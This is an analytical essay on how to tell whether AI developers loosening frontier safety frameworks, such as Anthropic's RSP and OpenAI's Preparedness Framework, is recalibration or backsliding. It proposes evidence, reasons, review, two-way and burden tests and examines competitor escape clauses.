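# Tests for whether an AI developer has loosened a safety commitment in good faith

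## What would it mean to loosen a safety commitment in good faith?

A safety framework states which dangerous abilities an AI developer will test its models for, and which safeguards must follow if a model has them. These are abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but the European Union and California have since built legal duties around them.

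The underlying idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what a good policy should contain: the capabilities that would make further development unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, procedures for spotting those capabilities early, and a readiness to pause if the protections fall behind. METR was also concerned from the start about how these policies would be revised. Under the heading of accountability, it asks for opportunities for third-party critique and for assurance that changes to the policy do not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

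### How a conditional commitment works

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, analyzes one such promise in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In the example, a model crosses it if its interactive advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals the weights can undo the training that makes the model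 refuse. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire.

Nobody can test for the tripwire directly, because the ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a real weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group. Developers instead use stand-ins, some of which are laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. The most common are sets of questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good expert adviser, but a good result is harder to interpret. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that developers must have the safeguards in place when tests suggest the threshold is close.

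Even a simple commitment rests on several guesses: that danger begins at the threshold, that the test tracks the threshold, that the buffer is wide enough, and that the safeguard works. Any of these could be wrong in either direction, and in 2023 nobody had much experience with them. When Anthropic launched its first policy, it wrote that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary.

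Provisions for updating are now a standard part of these documents, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. The company then posts the new text, usually with some account of the changes, such as an announcement, a changelog, or a redline (a copy with every textual change marked). The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions, dated from September 2023 to July 2026. Other developers revise less often. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts five versions from xAI, four from Google DeepMind,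 and two each from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

### Recalibration and backsliding

Suppose a developer commits to two safeguards for any model that correctly answers 60 percent of a set of hard virology questions. The company will release the model only behind a filter that stops at least 99 in 100 expert attempts to extract weapons advice, and it will pay an outside laboratory to attack the filter before each release. The purpose is to keep amateurs from getting expert help with a pathogen.

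A year later the company runs a better test, a trial in which novices try to grow a harmless virus with or without the model's help. Models that score 60 help no more than a search engine does, and real help begins at about 75. The company raises the threshold to 75. This loosens the commitment, since some models that would have needed the filter no longer do. But the new threshold is a better estimate of where the danger starts. Changing a commitment because its original setting was wrong for its purpose is recalibration. If the trial had shown real help beginning at 45, the company would have had the same reason to lower the threshold.

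Now suppose the company replaces the filter with a system that verifies users' identities and reviews their conversations, and that expert attackers beat no more often than they beat the filter. If the new system really protects as well as the old one, this too is recalibration, even though the text of the framework changes a good deal. Whether the claim of equal protection is credible depends on who measured it and how.

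In the next version, the company drops the outside laboratory because its attacks took three weeks each and delayed launches. The company had learned nothing to suggest that the attacks were useless. This is backsliding, which means weakening a commitment because it has become burdensome to keep, without serving its purpose any better.

The type of edit doesn't show which of these has happened. If the company raised the threshold from 60 to 75 without any trial, in the week that its new model scored 68, the new version would read exactly as it does in the honest case. And dropping the laboratory would look like recalibration if, over ten releases, it had never found a weakness that the company's own testers had missed.

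Removing a commitment still deserves closer scrutiny than changing a number in it, whatever the developer's motive, because a developer can't breach a duty that no longer exists. After the threshold moves to 75, outsiders can still argue that 75 is too high, watch for a model that crosses it, and show that the developer broke the commitment if no filter follows. Many real edits lie between these cases, as when a company replaces a number with an adjective or "will" with "may", so that the clause remains but nobody can say what would violate it. A workable definition of a material change has to include all of these edits. Zhu provides one, under which a change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer must disclose, or what follows.

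When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, people argued over, among other things, the difference between adjusting a commitment and removing it. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as learning from design flaws. A commenter on the post replied that people had expected Anthropic to be "adjusting mitigations as they learned more", not removing its if-then commitments altogether. Karnofsky answered that a completely new kind of risk management framework should be expected to change dramatically, and denied ever having understood that only the details would change. Another commenter objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

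Taken literally, that last objection is too broad. Frameworks normally provide for their own revision, so it would make nearly all of them empty from the day of publication. Karnofsky also claims less for frameworks than the objection implies. He argues that they work because falling short of a published standard is embarrassing, and companies will go to some trouble to avoid the embarrassment. But the objection does identify the weak point. A promise that its maker can revise has force only to the extent that the maker suffers for a bad revision, and the maker will suffer little if outsiders cannot tell backsliding from recalibration.

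### Why outsiders cannot judge motive directly

Good faith depends on why a developer made a change, and the people who know that work for the developer. Even they may struggle to say whether they changed a rule because it was burdensome or because they learned it was flawed, since a company has little reason to ask whether a rule serves its purpose until the rule becomes a burden. Karnofsky argues that an honest assessment should take that burden into account. A requirement that demands enormous effort for a modest gain in safety can pull safety staff away from more important work, and it tempts everyone to satisfy the letter of the rule rather than its spirit. If that is right, a developer who admits that a commitment became too burdensome is not necessarily admitting to backsliding. The test is whether the change serves the commitment's purpose at least as well.

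Informed readers can change their minds about the same revision. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, report that their first reaction to Anthropic's February 2026 revision was "rather negative" but became more positive on closer study, largely because it came with new reporting duties.

Another obstacle is that developers seldom state the purpose of a commitment in measurable terms. The best evidence for this is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study that scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. No developer reached 25 percent on defining, in a form that outsiders could verify, how much risk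 it will tolerate. If the invented threshold rises from 60 to 75, a reader who does not know what level of risk the company was aiming for cannot tell whether the new number still meets that target or changes it.

Two of the twelve companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare versions. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams attack its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind had described one threshold as AI research accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. The next version replaced those rates with "historical rates" and dropped the "2x". Stelling and colleagues conclude that outside observers cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening without changelogs that give reasons for the changes.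 They accept that a company may have learned its earlier commitments were badly calibrated, but object that nobody outside could check.

They caution that public text and internal practice can change separately. A company might strengthen what it does while simplifying what it publishes, or the reverse. Practice can also fall short of a text that hasn't changed. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing those results.

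The scoring method rewards firm and specific wording, so a developer that replaces a precise number with a vague phrase loses points even if the number was wrong. This makes the score a reasonable way to detect weaker promises, but not to determine whether a weaker promise is also backsliding.

### Five tests, and how a revision passes or fails them

A developer's motive cannot be observed directly, so each test relies instead on the evidence the developer cites, the text it publishes, the procedure it followed, or its record over several revisions. The proposals differ a good deal in how explicit they are.

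| Test | Question | Who has proposed it, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence test | Does the developer cite something learned since it made the commitment that shows the setting was wrong? | Implied. Anthropic says in its current policy that it will update as it learns more; commenters under Karnofsky's post accept changes of that kind |
| Reasons test | Does the developer publish what changed, in which direction and why? | Stated. METR in its 2023 post; Stelling and colleagues, who want changelogs with reasons; Zhu, who wants every material change listed with its direction |
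| Review test | Did someone independent of the developer examine the change, preferably before it took effect? | Partly stated. METR asks in the same post for third-party critique and unhurried changes, without requiring a review of each revision |
| Two-way test | Does the developer also tighten commitments when evidence points that way? | Implied by the complaint of Stelling and colleagues that commitments have weakened without clear justification |
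| Burden test | Does the developer demand stronger proof for loosening a commitment than for tightening it? | Implied by the complaint, under Karnofsky's post, that a promise open to change at any time is no commitment |

The reasons test is the best supported, because lawmakers have adopted a version of it. Zhu notes that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a changelog of how and why the framework changed.

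The rows for the two-way test and the burden test are reconstructions. None of the works cited there states the test outright, but their complaints make little sense without something like it. Critics who object that a developer's revisions keep weakening its commitments assume that an honest reviser would sometimes have found a commitment too lax. Critics who object that a promise is worthless if its maker can drop it at will assume that dropping it should be hard. Karnofsky disagrees with the second assumption. He thinks people should judge each change on its merits, with no strong presumption that change as such is bad or fine. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, which is different from making all policies hard to change. This view is compatible with the evidence test but not with the burden test, which amounts to a presumption against loosening.

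On each test, a revision gets one of four verdicts: met, partly met, not met, or impossible to check from outside. In the invented commitment, the company meets the evidence test if it raises its threshold to 75 and publishes the trial behind the new number. It partly meets the test if it makes several changes at once and the trial supports only the new threshold. It does not meet the test if it cites nothing new. If it says that unpublished internal results justify the change, the verdict is "impossible to check from outside", however good those results may be.

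That fourth verdict is easy to confuse with failure, and which one applies depends on what the test requires. The reasons test requires a developer to publish its reasons, so a developer that publishes none fails. The burden test concerns how much proof the decision-makers demanded. A board that insisted on strong evidence before loosening a rule would most likely have done so in a closed meeting, so unless the developer publishes the standard of proof it applied, outsiders can't know whether there was one.

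## Did the developer learn something new that justifies the change?

To meet the evidence test, a developer needs a finding that it didn't have when it wrote the commitment. The finding must also help show whether this particular rule is too strict, because a developer can learn a great deal that is irrelevant to that question.

The evidence may be about the danger, the safeguard or the wording of the commitment. Each kind supports different changes, and a developer can easily cite one kind to justify a change that only another could support.

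### What each kind of evidence can justify

Evidence about the danger can justify moving a threshold. It comes from tests of models, from incidents, and from uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. In its first policy, Anthropic said that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. In October 2024 it turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. Anthropic explains that it wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer believes these abilities, at the level it first considered, call for ASL-3. That is the right kind of reason for the change, but Anthropic cites no result that led to its new belief.

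To justify raising a threshold, the developer needs evidence that it was set too low, for example that models which crossed it did not help anyone cause harm. A finding that today's model is harmless does not justify loosening the commitment, because an if-then commitment only takes effect once a model crosses the threshold.

Evidence that a safeguard fails, that it is more burdensome than expected, or that something else works better can justify replacing it. Anthropic used to run its full assessments after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model, and in 2024 it moved to six. The company says the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. If so, the longer interval serves the purpose of the assessments better.

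But the cost of a safeguard is not evidence about the size of the danger. If a safeguard turns out to be impossible, the developer can still keep its original commitment by not deploying the model. To justify deploying anyway, it needs another argument, such as the one Anthropic made in 2026 about what its rivals would do. In announcing that revision, Anthropic also quoted the research organisation RAND, which says that its top security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund point out that the standard Anthropic now includes only among its recommendations for the whole industry is SL4, one level down. The quotation illustrates how hard the problem gets, but it doesn't show that SL4 is out of reach.

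A developer may learn that nobody can measure a commitment as it is worded. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and it revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, steady or slowing overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

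Evidence that a threshold can't be measured justifies making it clearer. Such a threshold is as likely to be too lax as too strict, so its replacement should be about as demanding and easier to check. Google DeepMind's removal of "2x" from its research threshold did not make the threshold easier to check, although DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu finds that developers repeatedly remove numbers from thresholds when revising them. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer from its testing rules on the grounds that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. That may well be true, but Anthropic could also have responded to that uncertainty by keeping a wide margin.

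### How far one result should move a reader

Evidence supports loosening a commitment only if it is more likely to turn up when the commitment was too strict than when it was right. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, the evidence shouldn't change anyone's view of whether the commitment was too strict, however much work went into gathering it.

Ambiguous results tend to have ratios close to 1, and in February 2026 Anthropic described its biological evidence as ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave unclear results.

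Six days before that announcement, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published a trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading chatbots of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of those 77 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the other 76 (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

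Suppose a developer had set its threshold at the level of these models and now wants to cite the trial as a reason to raise it. Say the threshold is right if such models triple a novice's odds of success, and too strict if they don't help at all. Before the trial, a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance (the prior) that the threshold is too strict.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, so it would have missed one 27 percent of the time. If the models gave no help, a standard test would find no significant difference about 95 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 95/27, or about 3.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 30 to 70 by 3.5 gives 105 to 70, which is a posterior probability of 60 percent that the threshold is too strict.

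If the developer was instead worried about a doubling of the odds, the trial would have missed it about 64 percent of the time. The ratio falls to 95/64, or about 1.5, and the posterior is 39 percent. So the same null result is fair evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. A reader can't tell which calculation applies unless the developer has said how much help is too much.

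These calculations use only the fact that the difference was not significant. The exact counts favor "no help" somewhat more strongly, but other results from the same trial are evidence against it.

### How a selected result misleads

Participants with chatbots did better on four of the five individual tasks in that trial. In cell culture, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. That gap just missed significance overall but reached it among participants who attended nearly every session. The chatbot group also did better on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that chatbots raise success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer that wants to loosen a threshold and a critic who objects can therefore both cite the trial accurately,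 the developer using the completion rates and the critic using the cell culture results.

Another study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), had a very different main result. Novices solved hard biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had no chatbot. The two studies used several of the same models. Their results are compatible because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out by hand, but a developer that cited only one study would leave its readers badly informed. Almost 90 percent of participants in the Zhang study also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information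 despite the models' safeguards.

A null result is much weaker evidence if the company chose which trials to publish. Suppose the threshold is right, models at that level do triple a novice's odds, and the company runs five independent trials like Hong's. Each has a 27 percent chance of missing the effect, so the chance that at least one misses it is 79 percent. If the threshold is too strict, at least one null result is practically certain. So if the company publishes a null result whenever it gets one and keeps the other trials to itself, the likelihood ratio is only 100/79, or about 1.3. A reader who starts out 30 percent confident that the threshold is too strict would move to 35 percent if they knew the other trials had been run but not how they came out, and to 60 percent if they thought there was only one trial.

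Researchers guard against this by pre-registering, which means filing a public record of what they will measure before they start. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance and filed their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. They did later lower the amount of virus that counted as success in one task. This was a clean recalibration because they were still blind to the groups and could not have known which one it would favor. By contrast, a developer revising its own framework usually knows which of its models the change will help.

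### The timing check

Outsiders can compare when the evidence became available, when the commitment was about to restrict the developer, and when the developer changed the commitment. If the developer learned that the commitment was wrong, the change should follow the evidence fairly closely. If the evidence is two years old and the change comes two weeks before a launch that the commitment would have delayed, the launch is the more likely explanation.

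On March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have had to define the ASL-4 tests once it had an ASL-3 model. When it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already acknowledged that models in the near future might need ASL-3, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It therefore dropped the promise about two months before it would probably have had to keep it. Anthropic said that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the old approach would add needless complexity. That may be a good reason, but Anthropic doesn't tie it to anything it learned that spring.

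Critics noticed Anthropic's timing. Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the day news broke that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model to trigger ASL-3. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the lack of an explanation may matter most when a change comes close to a high-stakes deployment decision.

There is an innocent explanation for such timing, though. People read a rule most closely when they have to carry it out, so staff who build to a standard for the first time will find its flaws just before it binds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company took steps to implement the standard before any model required it, because it expected one soon. Some lessons come only from that work. One new control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, and Anthropic says that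 installing it forced the company to understand how data moved through those systems.

Late timing alone is weaker evidence of backsliding than it looks. Suppose 80 percent of backsliding and 50 percent of honest corrections happen in the last few months before a commitment binds. Late timing then multiplies the odds of backsliding by only 1.6. A more useful test is whether the stated reason depends on something the company could learn only by doing the work. Reasons based on unexpected costs or technical failures usually pass this test. A company could judge which attackers matter at any time, and Anthropic's security change of May 2025 rested on a judgment of that kind.

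Changing a commitment early avoids the suspicion that a late change would raise, but the developer has less evidence to justify it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was restructuring its policy before reaching the higher capability levels. It therefore had no experience of implementing the safeguards for those levels, and could only forecast that they "might prove outright impossible" without collective action. That forecast may be right, but it is not the same as having tried and failed.

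Evidence also goes out of date. Anthropic complains that stronger models are out by the time laboratory studies finish. OpenAI released GPT-5 during Hong's trial, which ran from June to August 2025 and was published the following February. Such a result can still help locate a threshold, because the level of ability at which models become useful to novices doesn't change when a new model is released. But it can't show whether the newest model has crossed that threshold, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

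### Saying in advance what would justify loosening

A developer can remove much of this doubt by stating beforehand which findings would lead it to loosen a commitment. The invented company with a threshold of 60 percent on virology questions could promise to raise it only if a pre-registered trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds found no significant difference. Such a result would have a likelihood ratio of 95/20, or 4.75, and would raise a reader's confidence from 30 to 67 percent. The Hong trial would not qualify because it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling, and the company could not decide after seeing the result that the trial was good enough.

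Real examples are much looser. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, it had not established that the model needed them. It said then that it would keep testing and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold for requiring them. It is good practice to announce such a condition along with the precaution, but Anthropic did not say which test results would satisfy it. The condition also covers only the treatment of one model, not changes to the policy itself.

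An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, required the company to "pre-specify empirical evidence" that would show an ASL-3 system was operating within the accepted range of risk. That rule was for monitoring safeguards, but a developer that can specify what would show a safeguard is working can presumably do the same for evidence that it is unnecessary.

In its current policy, Anthropic names a reason that should not justify a change. The policy requires a public roadmap of safety goals, and Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making those goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This falls somewhat short of a promise not to backslide, because Anthropic promises only to try and does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Anthropic has explained in more detail when a rival's conduct would release it from its own rules.

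A developer shouldn't fail the evidence test just because it didn't state in advance the conditions for loosening a commitment. No developer can foresee every finding that might matter, and a condition written in advance can be as badly chosen as the commitment it governs. But a developer that states a condition and then meets it gives outsiders much better grounds for trust than one that first gives its reason when it makes the change.

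### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check whether a developer cites evidence for a change, when the evidence is dated, and whether it is public, which is enough to judge some changes. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks from its categories, along with its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and could only guess that the company now thought these risks unlikely to be catastrophic, so that change does not meet the test. Anthropic does give a finding for the move from three months to six, but it published no record of which evaluations its teams had rushed or what they did with the extra time, so the verdict on that change is "impossible to check from outside".

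Outsiders cannot see evaluations a company didn't publish, or anything else it left out of its case. There is reason to think these omissions are not random. Williams and Freund report that one argument for the 2026 rewrite was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive can affect which tests a company runs and which results it mentions.

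The risk reports that Anthropic introduced with the rewrite make more evidence public, though Williams and Freund note that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also had to disclose when it redacts something from the public version of a report, but outsiders still can't learn about a trial that the company never included in the report. Readers who see one null result don't know whether the company ran one trial or five, so they can't tell whether to believe 60 percent or 35 percent.

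## Does a rival's behaviour count as a good reason?

A developer can also argue for loosening a commitment on the grounds that its competitors don't keep similar ones, so keeping its own does little good. It can make this argument without having learned anything about its own models or safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all openly reserved the right to use this reason, and METR was already proposing wording for it in 2023.

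### What the clauses allow

METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones raced ahead, so it suggested a clause that would let the cautious ones continue in some circumstances. Karnofsky offered a shorter "escape clause" in his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) serves the same purpose, and Anthropic's changelog lists no change to it since version 2.1. Google DeepMind says in one sentence of its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

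The most detailed clause is section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each.

| Clause | When it applies | What the developer may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion | The developer believes that others' scaling poses unacceptably high risks, and it has "exhausted other avenues" for preventing them | Continue scaling, in some scenarios | Tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe"; keep working for limits that bind every developer |
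| Karnofsky's example for the Carnegie Endowment | An actor that ignores the commitments "is close to building more capable models than ours" | "Cease adhering to these commitments" | Nothing stated, though Karnofsky refers readers to METR's wording |
| Anthropic, versions 2.1 and 2.2 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses "a serious risk for the world" | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own; invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
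| OpenAI, section 4.3 | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area | Assess that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; acknowledge the adjustment publicly; stay more protective than the other developer and share information to validate that claim |
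| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other organizations do not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own | Nothing stated |

Karnofsky's clause applies only when a careless rival is close to taking the lead. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses apply even when the rival is a year behind, provided it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could also act on a forecast, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the event has happened. METR's clause is the most demanding, since a developer can't use it without telling the authorities that its own work is unsafe.

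Anthropic dropped its footnote when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Appendix A of the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists three commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. Under the third commitment, if a competitor adopts a significantly better individual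 safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay anything.

This reverses the default. Under the footnote, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in force unless it concluded that a rival was careless. Under the appendix, its promise to delay applies only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or well behind. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and in those cases the appendix doesn't require it to delay, though the footnote would have kept its safeguards in force.

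The condition about careful competitors is also hard to satisfy, because it fails if even one company is careless. If there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of supplying the evidence, the chance that all four will is only 41 percent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of intentions and says that solving the coordination problem would take a different sort of mechanism.

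### Who decides that OpenAI has met its own conditions?

OpenAI's conditions amount to a good-faith test that the company wrote for itself. They require evidence, disclosure and a limit on how far the loosening can go, but OpenAI judges whether each one is met. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations on safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

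OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has crossed a threshold without comparable safeguards. Outsiders can test the rival's model and try to break its protections only if the rival has released it. The framework also covers models that have been developed but not released, although OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases a high-risk system". It is unclear what would make safeguards comparable. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls OpenAI's own standard for High models "super vague", and it is hard to show that a rival has fallen short of a vague standard. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the evidence that convinces it.

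Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has met the condition about overall risk. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it does not say how large an increase in the risk of such harm would be "meaningful", and it does not commit to publishing its assessment. It also does not say whether it would compare the new risk with the level before the rival acted or the level after.

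Public acknowledgement is much easier to verify, at least when it happens. If OpenAI says nothing, it has either changed nothing or broken the condition. Outsiders have some chance of telling which, because OpenAI also promises to publish information about the safeguards on any model above the High threshold, redacted where necessary. A careful reader could compare successive releases and notice that a protection was missing. However, the condition sets no deadline, so OpenAI could make the adjustment first and acknowledge it later.

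Others could verify that OpenAI remained more protective than its rival only if OpenAI shared enough information, and the framework doesn't specify who would receive it. The comparison may also have no clear answer, because one company might have the better filter and the other the better protection against theft of its weights.

Section 4.3 also contains no promise to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves its own. A developer that loosened its commitment only because a rival was careless should be willing to make that promise.

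Another provision may let OpenAI avoid this procedure. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards on an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. A careless competitor could therefore lower what OpenAI considers sufficient without OpenAI invoking section 4.3 or acknowledging an adjustment. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together.

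### The argument from marginal risk

The argument for these clauses rests on marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what others already cause. Suppose 100 amateurs a year would try to make a dangerous pathogen if a model gave them expert help, and each one who gets help has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A company's current filter stops 99 of them. A cheaper filter would stop 90, letting ten through instead of one. If no other model offers this help, switching to the cheaper filter raises the expected number of catastrophes per year from 0.001 to 0.01, an increase of 0.009.

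Now a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter, and 95 of the 100 amateurs use it. The company's filter matters only for the other five, who can't get the rival's model. Switching to the looser filter now raises the expected number from 0.09505 to 0.0955. This increase of 0.00045 is a twentieth of the increase before the rival's release. If the stricter filter also blocks legitimate biologists, or takes up staff who could do more good elsewhere, it may no longer be worth keeping.

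This works because an amateur needs only one source of help, so the rival's model substitutes for the company's. Not all dangers substitute for each other in this way. If the company worries that its own model might escape its control, a rival's model escaping too doesn't make that any less harmful. Weakening the company's controls still adds as much risk as before, although the increase is a smaller share of a larger total. A developer that cites a rival should therefore have to show that the rival's conduct has reduced what the safeguard achieves. None of the clauses directly requires this. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could require it if OpenAI measured the increase in absolute terms, but the company could instead measure it as a percentage of a total that its rival has already raised. Section 4.3 applies to AI self-improvement on the same terms as to biology, although the argument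 is much weaker for self-improvement.

When the commitment is to pause, developers argue instead that stopping would leave the least careful company in front. Anthropic relied on this argument for the 2026 rewrite.

Even where the marginal-risk argument works, whether the change is recalibration depends on the commitment's purpose. If the commitment was meant to lower the total risk to the world, replacing a filter that no longer does so is recalibration. But if it was meant to keep the company's own models from contributing to a catastrophe, the rival's behavior is irrelevant, and a developer that cites it has changed the purpose. Anthropic describes its earlier policy in the second way, as a commitment to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description overlooks the footnote, in which Anthropic did take other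 developers' behavior into account.

### Small increments and interested judges

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose every developer considers a 5 percent rise in total risk too small to be meaningful, and measures it from the current total. Ten such rises would increase the total by 63 percent, even though each one is within the rule. Each developer can also cite the one that loosened before it, so a single careless release could be used to justify a whole series of changes.

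OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent this, but the minimum it sets depends on how protective the rival is. If every developer adopted the same rule, they could all loosen their safeguards until they were only slightly more protective than the least careful company.

The marginal-risk calculation also treats other developers' conduct as fixed, but one company's safeguards affect what others do. Karnofsky himself observes that governments find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow. A company that drops a safeguard because its rivals lack it therefore weakens the case for making those rivals adopt it. One commenter under his post argued similarly that if no company has to prove its models safe before release, releasing them without proof becomes standard practice.

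OpenAI's clause, which drew criticism when the framework came out (Fortune, 2025), also leaves the company to judge whether its rival has been careless. Because that finding lets the company loosen its own safeguards, it has a reason to reach it on thin evidence, which is usually all it will have. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards, and to some extent even how capable their models are. He offers this as a reason not to promise a pause whenever evidence about competitors is missing, but it is just as good a reason to doubt a company that says it has confirmed a competitor's negligence.

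Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, its risk report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The old footnote did not require a published comparison. The current policy does, but no outside reviewer has to agree with it.

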